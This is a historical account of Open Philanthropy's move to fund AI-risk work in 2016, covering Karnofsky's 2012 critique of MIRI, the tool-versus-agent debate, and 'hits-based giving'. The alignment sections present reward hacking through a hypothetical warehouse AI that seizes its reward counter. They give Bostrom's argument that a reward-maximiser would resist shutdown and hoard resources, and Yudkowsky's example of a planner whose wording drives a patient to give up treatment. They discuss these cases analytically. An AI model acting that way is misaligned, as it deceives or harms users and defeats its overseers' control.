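# Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritise advanced AI risk, and its first grants to CHAI and MIRI

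## The funder, the cause and the people in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence one of its main priorities. It advised two donors, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away most of their fortune. Within months it recommended $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit whose research Open Philanthropy's reviewers had judged unpromising. Very few people then worked on AI risk, and hardly any large donors funded that work.

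### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of all sizes. GiveWell became a central institution of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of doing the most good. In 2011 GiveWell opened a second line of research, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any sector.

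That same year GiveWell's founders met Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter who had just created a foundation, Good Ventures, with Moskovitz. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. In December her *Guest post from Cari Tuna* announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's first and second choices that season. By June 2012 the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). They shared one list of priorities and one process for funding requests, but each kept full authority over its own money.

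The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the reasoning. The project was then only a brand with a logo and a website, and its staff formally worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. It was still part of GiveWell when it chose AI risk in 2016, so a charity evaluator known for wanting proof now included a program working on a highly speculative cause. The two split on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that one reason was that Open Philanthropy's work was much more debatable than GiveWell's, and he did not want it to damage GiveWell's reputation.

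The money came from Tuna and Moskovitz throughout. Good Ventures paid most of the early grants directly. From mid-2015, most grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally controls the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. This is why Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants. In practice, under the process it described in 2016, every grant needed approval from both Tuna, its president, and Karnofsky, its executive director. At a public event in June 2017, Karnofsky spoke of grants that he and Tuna would make if the money were theirs, then corrected himself, saying "It's Cari's money", according to GiveWell's (2017) transcript.

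In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described the steps before a grant was signed off. A "grant investigator", usually the programme officer for the cause, first found out what the money would buy, who else might pay and what could go wrong. The investigator then needed permission to express "strong interest", so that applicants did not spend weeks on an unwanted proposal. The two sides settled the details after that. The process did not require a track record or a body of evidence. Toner named two kinds of grant that the staff found especially attractive. One was support for an unusually capable or like-minded person or organisation that was short of funds, where the strength of the particular idea mattered less. The other was a proposal that filled a hole in a field. CHAI, a new academic centre at Berkeley, easily fits the second description, while MIRI fits the first less neatly.

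By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had also written down how far Tuna and Karnofsky should defer to their specialists. They had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each programme officer's grants. For another 40 per cent, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 per cent could go ahead after some basic checks, even if the grants made no sense to them. Karnofsky told the 2017 audience that he and Tuna were not experts in the causes they funded. In a technical field such as AI, their decisions therefore depended heavily on whom they chose to trust.

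### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy regarded the choice of causes as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. It looked at many areas briefly, studied the promising ones in more depth, and then committed to a few "focus areas" for several years. Open Philanthropy defined its three criteria roughly as follows:

- **Importance:** how many individuals the issue affects, how deeply, and how much good a major victory would do. Lower odds of a global catastrophe count as a good here, alongside income and health.
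- **Neglectedness:** how little attention the cause gets from others, above all from other major philanthropists, relative to its importance.
- **Tractability:** whether a funder has clear ways of contributing to significant progress.

A cause had to be strong on "some combination" of these. Open Philanthropy did not set a minimum for each or multiply them into a score, so weighing one against another took a great deal of judgement.

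Open Philanthropy had already chosen and staffed farm animal welfare by the autumn of 2015, and that choice shows how it applied its criteria. Its *Treatment of Animals in Industrial Agriculture* (2013) first addressed importance. American farming involves billions of animals a year, and advocates reported that most of them lived in conditions that might cause extreme suffering. The cause was also neglected. Donors gave generously to animals, but mostly to cats and dogs. The Humane Society of the United States, by far the largest national animal welfare group, had a budget of roughly $140 million, but its farm animal team had 11 staff and about $1 million. Counting help from other departments, farm animal work might have received 5 to 10 per cent of the budget.

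Tractability took longer to establish. The 2013 report offered no firm view of what any strategy would achieve per dollar. In September 2015, Karnofsky (2015) announced in *Incoming Program Officer* that Open Philanthropy had hired Lewis Bollard from the Humane Society. Bollard looked for an approach that worked and found it in campaigns to make food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. At any time, about 265 million American hens lived in cages the size of a microwave oven, typically 4 to 11 birds to a cage. Advocacy groups together spent less than $1 million a year on the issue and had fewer than seven people working on it full time, yet since 2014 they had won pledges from over 100 major companies. Bollard (2016), in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, estimated that the pledges would spare about 125 million hens a year once companies carried them out.

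Bollard then estimated the benefit per dollar. If the campaigns had only brought the change forward by five years, they would prevent 625 million hen-years in cages (125 million hens × 5 years). The groups had spent about $2.5 million on corporate campaigning, which gives 250 hen-years per dollar. The figure fell to about 38 when he added the first year of Open Philanthropy's own grants ($1.5 million) and, as an upper limit, $12.5 million for a 2008 ballot measure and every undercover egg investigation ever done in the country. The estimate varied more than sixfold depending on which costs were included, but both figures compared well with the alternatives Bollard knew of.

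Two difficulties remained, and both also apply to causes other than hen welfare. First, the arithmetic doesn't measure how much a hen's suffering matters, and anyone who thinks it matters very little will reject the cause at the first criterion. Second, tractability and neglectedness can conflict. Bollard's biggest worry was that the advocates had been winning so fast that they might have managed without the money. He answered with the example of one group, Mercy for Animals, which had done almost nothing on cages except undercover investigations until Open Philanthropy began talking to it about support. Its new campaign then won over the Safeway supermarket chain within about three months. This is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy contributed to that victory, but weaker evidence that it contributed to the others.

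### Machine learning and the value alignment problem

Most AI research in 2016 was machine learning. The programmer designs an algorithm that learns from data how to make predictions, rather than writing out rules for the task. In notes from 2015 conversations with its advisers, Open Philanthropy gave the example of picking out all the images of dogs in a set.

Most of the progress of those years came from deep learning, a form of machine learning. It uses a neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in many layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight. Training compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across a great many examples. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, and it is usually hard to say what any one of them does.

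In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Researchers often combine this method with deep learning, as DeepMind did in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

This works well when someone can write down the right reward. In GiveWell's transcript, Karnofsky contrasted maximising the money in a bank account, which is simple to define, with making the world a nice place, which is not. People care most about goals like the second. The value alignment problem is how to make an AI system's objectives match what people actually want.

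Suppose engineers train a system to run a warehouse, and a software counter gives it one point for each hour of orders filled correctly. Over 1,000 hours, filling orders correctly earns 1,000 points. But the counter can register up to 100 points an hour. If the system can take control of the counter in 50 hours, it can collect 100 points in each of the remaining 950 hours, or 95,000 in all. This plan scores much higher on the measure the engineers gave it. The system may accurately model what the engineers want, but its training rewarded points, which were only a proxy for filled orders.

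People disagreed about whether an AI system that seized control of its own reward would be dangerous or merely useless. Open Philanthropy's first report on the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed this behaviour among the reasons to doubt the danger, since a badly designed AI might just set its reward to the maximum and do nothing worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued the opposite in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a system designed to keep its reward at the maximum has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off and to gather ever more resources to protect that reward. His argument has force if the system plans far ahead and can act widely in the world, but not if it is designed to maximise reward only over the next few seconds. The report acknowledged that such broad, planning agents might arrive late, after other kinds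 of advanced AI had already changed the situation.

Some researchers try to avoid hand-written rewards altogether by having the system learn the goal from people. Karnofsky described a 2017 experiment, whose main authors included Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. No ready-made reward for a backflip existed, so a person watched pairs of short clips of the robot moving and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The system worked out what to aim for from these choices.

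### A very small field

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, was the most prominent academic working on the problem. He had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) called the standard textbook for AI students. People routinely infer what others want by watching them, and then help. Russell wanted AI systems to learn in a similar way. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $342,727 from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, for a project on this idea.

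MIRI began outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its work drew more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than on machine learning. GiveWell's staff had talked with MIRI for years, partly because GiveWell's readers kept showing interest in it. Karnofsky had at first been publicly sceptical of MIRI.

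Inside Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, worked on global catastrophic risks, and Daniel Dewey was the programme officer for AI. Both had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. For technical judgement the funder leaned on four young machine learning researchers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.)

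MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. Together, that was a little over $2 million a year, about 2 per cent of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016 outside GiveWell's top charities. The other organisations in Open Philanthropy's survey of the field were too new to have published figures. The largest single sum was a $10 million donation that Elon Musk announced in 2015, for the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. Researchers submitted about 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Many had probably wanted to do this work already and lacked only the money, while others probably applied because money was available.

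Karnofsky thought the field stayed small partly because senior researchers already had their own interests, and junior researchers saw no career in a subject without senior people. He also knew that nobody could directly observe whether a grant had made a distant catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to count the people working on the problem, ask its technical advisers how good they were, and try to increase both their number and their quality.

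Because the field was so small, the people who could judge this work were largely the people who did it, or their friends and former colleagues. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, was a GiveWell research analyst by 2015. Amodei and Steinhardt had gone with Karnofsky to discuss strategy with MIRI in 2013, and in 2016 they helped to review its papers. A funder new to the subject had few other places to go for advice, but these ties made a fully independent opinion hard to get.

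### Main events, 2012 to 2017

- **2012:** Karnofsky publishes a critique of the Singularity Institute, the future MIRI.
- **January 2015:** Open Philanthropy staff attend the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI risk.
- **August 2015:** The funder's first report on the cause appears on GiveWell's website as *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).
- **April 2016:** Karnofsky sets out "hits-based giving", the policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.
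- **6 May 2016:** Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announces that AI risk will be a major priority that year.
- **29 August 2016:** The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announces its launch grant.
- **Second half of 2016:** Open Philanthropy recommends its first grant to MIRI and publishes the critical reviews of MIRI's research.
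- **March 2017:** It recommends a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory.
- **1 June 2017:** Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell.
- **Later in 2017:** It raises its support for MIRI to $3.75 million.

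## How Karnofsky changed his mind, 2007 to 2015

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and remained unconvinced for most of the next seven years. He found the subject fascinating, and accepted that very powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily share human aims. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, as he recalled in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), so he looked at who else believed them and found hardly anyone with relevant credentials. MIRI's staff also seemed to think they might build a general AI well before anyone else, which he thought was unrealistic.

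In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in a post for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors. He never dismissed the topic, but he later changed his mind about how real the value alignment problem was and what the experts' lack of interest in it meant.

In 2011 Karnofsky began looking more closely at AI risk, mostly in his own time. GiveWell was planning GiveWell Labs, and people kept asking him about donating to MIRI.

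### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He posted the critique on Less Wrong, the online forum where he expected to find everyone who cared about the question. He thought withholding money from MIRI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

He began with MIRI's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome, and humans could not stop it. Because people value only a tiny subset of what is possible, almost any utility function would lead to disaster unless the AGI's designers took extreme care. MIRI therefore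 wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, whose utility function would be reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

Karnofsky doubted that such a theory could make an AGI safe. He imagined that MIRI had built one, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The argument could contain an error, or it could be a valid proof of the wrong property. The machine's model of the world could also have a flaw that appeared only after the machine began changing things. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find holes in "provably secure" schemes after decades of practice.

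He also thought MIRI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised software might transform the world long before any AGI existed and make earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Both figures were intuitions, and he admitted he had no tight argument for the first.

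The objection that attracted most attention was about tools and agents. Karnofsky described an agent as a program with two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data set D.
2. Carry out action A.

A tool has the same first step and a different second one:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the data set D.
2. Show the user the result in an understandable form, including what A would cause and which other actions score well.

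Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. The program has no goal it could advance by tricking the driver. All the software Karnofsky knew of could work this way, so he expected that an AGI could too. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. People could then use a tool AGI to study the alignment problem with experiments before anyone built an agent. He argued that MIRI was steering the field towards the more dangerous design by treating agents as the only option.

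The rest of the critique concerned MIRI as an organisation. Its supporters cited the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky had found no statement from either man agreeing with MIRI's specific views and suspected that they disagreed. MIRI published little for its size. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, yet they avoided goals that would have tested this belief, such as building a successful commercial product. MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080.

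Some donors told him that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an astronomical benefit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives has an expected value of 100 million lives, which no malaria charity can match. But nobody has evidence that could establish such a small probability, and the stranger can always promise more. Karnofsky thought donors should not take such estimates literally. He noted that Yudkowsky also rejected the argument, so on this point he disagreed more with MIRI's donors than with MIRI.

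### MIRI's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director since November 2011, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. In a comment under the critique, he wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Many of his reforms, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, came directly from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

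In July, Muehlhauser (2012) added in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements partly because it had not tried very hard to get them. MIRI had won court judgments against two former employees for the full amount stolen and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. In response to the argument about tiny probabilities, he said MIRI considered the probability of a large impact substantial. He also denied that its work depended on one narrow scenario, since MIRI wanted to train specialists who could judge which research was relevant as the technology changed. Karnofsky replied that such a broad mission raised his standard, because donors would have fewer specific results to check and would need more confidence in the team.

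Yudkowsky (2012) responded to the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that "just show people the plan" was a simple English phrase for something nobody knew how to program. A planning program cannot examine every possible action. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where a computer can count the moves in any solution exactly, it cannot find the shortest solution to every position. A planner for harder problems has to take shortcuts, and its plan depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal.

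Explaining the program's output was a bigger problem. The full explanation for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check it. The designers could score the program on how well users understand its predictions, but it would then choose its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the program reports that death is certain. The patient gives up and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease with no spending on treatment.

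He also challenged the claim that software normally works as a tool. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that communicates with them. Muehlhauser added that if agents are more powerful than tools, teams have an incentive to build them, so even if six careful teams built only tools, the seventh would still build an agent.

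Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in the comments, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky proposed computing AIXI's best policy, printing it, letting people question it, and revising the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a vast range of programs, none of which has to represent the world in terms a person would recognise. Its printed policy would therefore be a list of raw outputs.

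Karnofsky pointed out that the inner calculations of Google Maps are unreadable too, and that a good interface solves the problem. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended any particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its creators could find out, and asked for real cases in which development by testing and inspection had failed.

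Neither man persuaded the other, but Yudkowsky had found the weakness in the tool argument. A tool is safer than an agent only if people can understand and check its output before they act on it. His observation that famous AI researchers had not proposed tool AI is a much weaker argument. It is a reasonable excuse for MIRI not having discussed the idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea is right.

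### From San Francisco to Puerto Rico

GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's questions or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not seem to Karnofsky to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

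In January 2014 GiveWell started a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief first study of a cause. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, interviewed three senior computer scientists over the following months. Jacob Steinhardt joined him for GiveWell's conversations with Tom Mitchell (2014), who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Stuart Russell (2014). According to GiveWell's notes (2014), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said in April that the AI community was concerned about the risks of advanced AI to society.

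By June, Karnofsky was asking whether the field's inactivity came from justified confidence that nobody needed to act yet, or from neglect of something useful. He guessed it was neglect, and wrote that if he was right he hoped to make the cause a priority.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very close to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Russell agreed in print that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field said that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

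Karnofsky also read the critics, especially in the Edge.org discussion *The Myth of AI*, and found them unconvincing. Many attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Karnofsky was surprised that none of the AI researchers he read used anything like his own distinction between tools and agents.

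GiveWell had meanwhile paused its investigation to wait for the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Steinhardt and Howie Lempel, the programme officer for global catastrophic risks, attended. After the conference, prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* of March 2015 described the conference as "a major update" and AI risk as highly important, but GiveWell still ranked the cause below biosecurity. Elon Musk had just promised his $10 million, and it was unclear what funding gaps that would leave.

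During these years Karnofsky was also learning about reinforcement learning, which weakened his tool argument. The argument assumed that a program first lists and scores possible actions, and that a programmer can extract and display the results of this step. But reinforcement learning can train a neural network to go straight from observations to actions, without producing a readable list of options. Karnofsky concluded that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

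This weakens the tool argument but doesn't refute it, because engineers can still make a trained system print its chosen action and leave the decision to a person. However, they lose a trustworthy account of why the system chose that action, which was most of the tool's appeal. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, and Open Philanthropy listed his 2012 objection among its reasons for uncertainty in August 2015. By then he had given up a different claim, that the tool argument explained why experts ignored MIRI.

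### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky said the most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that every important topic has a community of people with deep knowledge and the credentials to prove it. Since such people did not endorse MIRI, he concluded that they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to state. By early 2015 he believed that no such community existed for the risks of advanced AI. These risks mix technical and social questions, have no direct link to any recognisable near-term problem, and do not fall naturally within any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

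Experts might have been silent because they had unstated counterarguments or because they had never studied the question. If they would stay silent 90 per cent of the time in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their silence doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Karnofsky's confidence in 2012 came instead from his background belief that there are always experts on important topics.

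A better test is to ask the experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher pressed for a reply gives a strong and relevant objection 60 per cent of the time if the field has hidden counterarguments, and 20 per cent of the time if it has none. The probability that three researchers in a row fail to give one is then 0.4³, or 0.064, if the counterarguments exist, and 0.8³, or 0.512, if they don't. Three failures would therefore multiply the odds that nobody had studied the matter by eight. This assumes that the three answer independently. Their answers are weaker evidence if one mutual friend chose them all, or if all three had chosen to attend a conference on AI risk.

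Karnofsky had decent evidence against the strong version of his old view, in which the experts shared a decisive refutation. *Superintelligence* gave critics a good reason to speak up, and the replies he read were scattered and often missed the point, as one would expect from people meeting an argument for the first time. In 2012 he had also guessed specifically what the hidden counterargument was, and when researchers finally responded, the ones he read did not use it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply had claimed that two well-known figures in AI, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, thought tool AI the most likely outcome, so the idea may have had some supporters.

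Some of the evidence had been available earlier. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, quoted Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, urging AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. In 2012 both Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser pointed out that Russell's textbook spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. Neither fact was an endorsement of MIRI's plans, but both were some evidence against the idea that the field had quietly refuted the subject. Karnofsky could have followed them up two years before Berger and Steinhardt spoke to Russell.

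The open letter is weaker evidence than it looks. Karnofsky acknowledged that it was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom, but Open Philanthropy argued that it was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories wanted research on losing control of advanced AI, their judgement counted in favour of the cause. If they did not, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which was also worrying. But a researcher could have thought carefully about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because the rest of the letter was sensible. That researcher would have had the kind of unstated counterargument that Karnofsky once suspected existed.

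Open Philanthropy tried to find good opposing arguments by contacting senior computer scientists and inviting readers to judge the Edge.org replies for themselves. But it published notes from only three of these conversations, much of the rest came through friends and its own advisers, and people who think a topic is silly seldom attend conferences about it. It would have learned more by choosing machine learning researchers at random, asking them to read the argument, and paying them to write their best objection. Karnofsky had enough evidence to stop treating silence as a refutation, but much less evidence that no good counterargument existed.

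If no field of experts exists, the absence of expert warnings is evidence neither for nor against the danger. The case then depends on the arguments and on the judgement of the people who make them. Karnofsky decided to hold a lack of expert endorsement less against an idea in future, and in April 2016 he made this a general principle of "hits-based giving". He also decided to give more weight to arguments that serious people in effective altruism were taking seriously.

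### The influence of effective altruism

When Karnofsky first met the people who later formed the effective altruism movement, he liked their way of reasoning but doubted their conclusions. Few of these people's achievements impressed him, and some of them were hard to work with. By 2016 he considered them the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. They had taken an early interest in several causes that his staff later judged outstanding, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. A conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014 also helped convince him that MIRI's leaders did not depend on tiny probabilities, as they generally expected to be able to argue for a chance of at least 1 or 10 per cent.

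In 2012 Karnofsky also distrusted any project that lacked "feedback loops", meaning repeated chances to try something, see the result and adjust, and MIRI's work had almost none. Reading history later softened this view. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned his way to supporting the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women long before most people did. Famous successes are a biased sample, because most of the confident reasoners who were wrong have been forgotten. Karnofsky considered this bias and thought it did not fully explain the successes, but his examples came from private reading, of which he kept no good records.

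Karnofsky said openly that these changes of mind had partly driven each other. He trusted the arguments about AI more because his opinion of effective altruists had risen, and one of the biggest reasons it had risen was that they seemed to have been right about AI. This makes the changes hard to weigh, because he may have counted the same evidence twice, once in judging the arguments and again in judging the people who made them.

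Karnofsky himself raised the possibility that friendships had influenced him, and judged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had much closer ties to the movement, and some of the views he heard came through Beckstead. His other housemates were less involved, and he had little social contact with the rest of the community outside work.

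Karnofsky already knew some of the same people in 2012, when he was at his most sceptical. Beckstead, Amodei and Tuna all commented on a draft of his critique that year. This supports him, because knowing them was not enough to change his mind. But social ties can matter without any pressure to conform, because they influence which experts a person talks to and whose reports seem reliable. Karnofsky learned what machine learning researchers thought largely from the ones he knew. He wrote that he had no good way of assessing whether he should have changed his mind sooner, and that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, or more so.

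### The first grant, 2015

By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the value alignment problem was real, but he was unsure whether it still needed his donors' money. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals offered a way to find out. The institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's donation in a first round, and Open Philanthropy followed the process closely in case good projects went unfunded.

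Lempel and Amodei reviewed the first applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising ones unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the review panel in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest. The institute awarded 37 grants, including one to a researcher at MIRI. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) acknowledged that some of the extra projects might have found funding elsewhere. But Open Philanthropy wanted the round as a whole to succeed, because a good researcher who applied and failed might lose interest in the subject for good.

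Musk's gift did not cover all the strong proposals, which was early evidence against the worry about crowding. Open Philanthropy also learned that the institute had passed on too optimistic an estimate of the number of high-quality applications. GiveWell saw a built-in tension in the institute's role, because it was both a partner in judging the proposals and a fundraiser with a reason to present them well. Applicants found some of the rules confusing, and the institute advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy decided that in any future competition, people from the relevant academic field would check the instructions before applicants saw them.

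The disclosures showed how small the field was. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the funding decision. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its new executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

In September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) raised AI risk to join biosecurity among its top priorities. Karnofsky had also revised his view that year of how soon very powerful AI might arrive, which made the cause even more attractive. Open Philanthropy concluded from its work on the grant that AI risk could occupy someone full time, as it explained in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, and began a trial with Dewey.

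## Hits-based giving, April 2016

On 4 April 2016, a month before announcing that AI risk would be a major priority, Karnofsky published *Hits-based Giving* on Open Philanthropy's website. He explained why a funder that had grown out of GiveWell would support projects with little evidence behind them, including some that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail. He suspected that philanthropy was a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for most of the good and make up for many failures.

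### The case for taking risks

Karnofsky began with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have the same expected value, which is the average of a grant's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the risky grant, this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented. The risky grant would have the higher expected value if its chance of success were above 10 per cent.

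The example is neutral about risk, as Karnofsky was in principle. Neutrality alone doesn't imply that the best real grants will often be risky, so he drew further reasons to expect this from the history of philanthropy, from what donors can do that governments and companies can't, and from venture capital.

Karnofsky chose his examples of past philanthropy for the size of their effects, and left open whether the effects were good. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to breed better crops for poor countries. Many people credit the "Green Revolution" that followed with saving over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s the feminist philanthropist Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) puts the amount the researchers needed at $40,000.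 Karnofsky's third example was the American conservative legal movement, whose donors spent heavily on distant goals with no way of predicting success.

A success like the Green Revolution can make up for many failures. Berger later put the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000 in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only one in a thousand of those billion lives, that is a million lives, which would cost about $5 billion to save through such programmes.

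But a list of successes doesn't show how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky raised this problem in a footnote, and answered that each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue before making the gift. However, a short list of donors doesn't limit how many projects each of them funded. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky called the case studies he had read "cherry-picked". At GiveWell's event in June 2017, someone asked him whether hits-based giving had historically done better than proven giving. He said he didn't know, because it was too hard to find all the things that hadn't worked. He thought the known successes made the approach worth a try, and they don't support a much stronger conclusion.

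The argument from comparative advantage doesn't depend on that missing record. Donors usually have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public. They can fund ideas that are unproven, may take decades, or seem important only to a specialist. This is a good reason for donors to take risks that others avoid, but also to be careful, since voters and shareholders who demand explanations sometimes stop bad projects too.

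Venture capitalists already work this way. According to *High risk high reward philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 20 per cent of the deals in the best venture funds produce 90 per cent of the returns, and 40 per cent of venture deals lose money. But that failure rate is much lower than the 90 per cent Karnofsky was prepared to accept, and investors also find out which of their investments made money.

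### Rules rejected and rules adopted

Karnofsky asked of each common rule of good giving whether it would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution. He thought seven rules were sound for many other decisions but wrong for this kind of philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would not:

- require strong evidence, which is expensive to produce and usually means that others have already funded the idea thoroughly;
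- look for a high probability of success;
- defer to expert opinion or conventional wisdom, though it wanted to know what both were;
- avoid controversy, since none of his historical successes had been free of it;
- expect to justify itself fully in writing;
- put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and "echo chambers";
- avoid looking overconfident and underinformed, even at some real risk of being both.

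He qualified several of these. For instance, he thought it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with Open Philanthropy about it. When experts disagreed, he wanted his staff to learn enough to choose a side.

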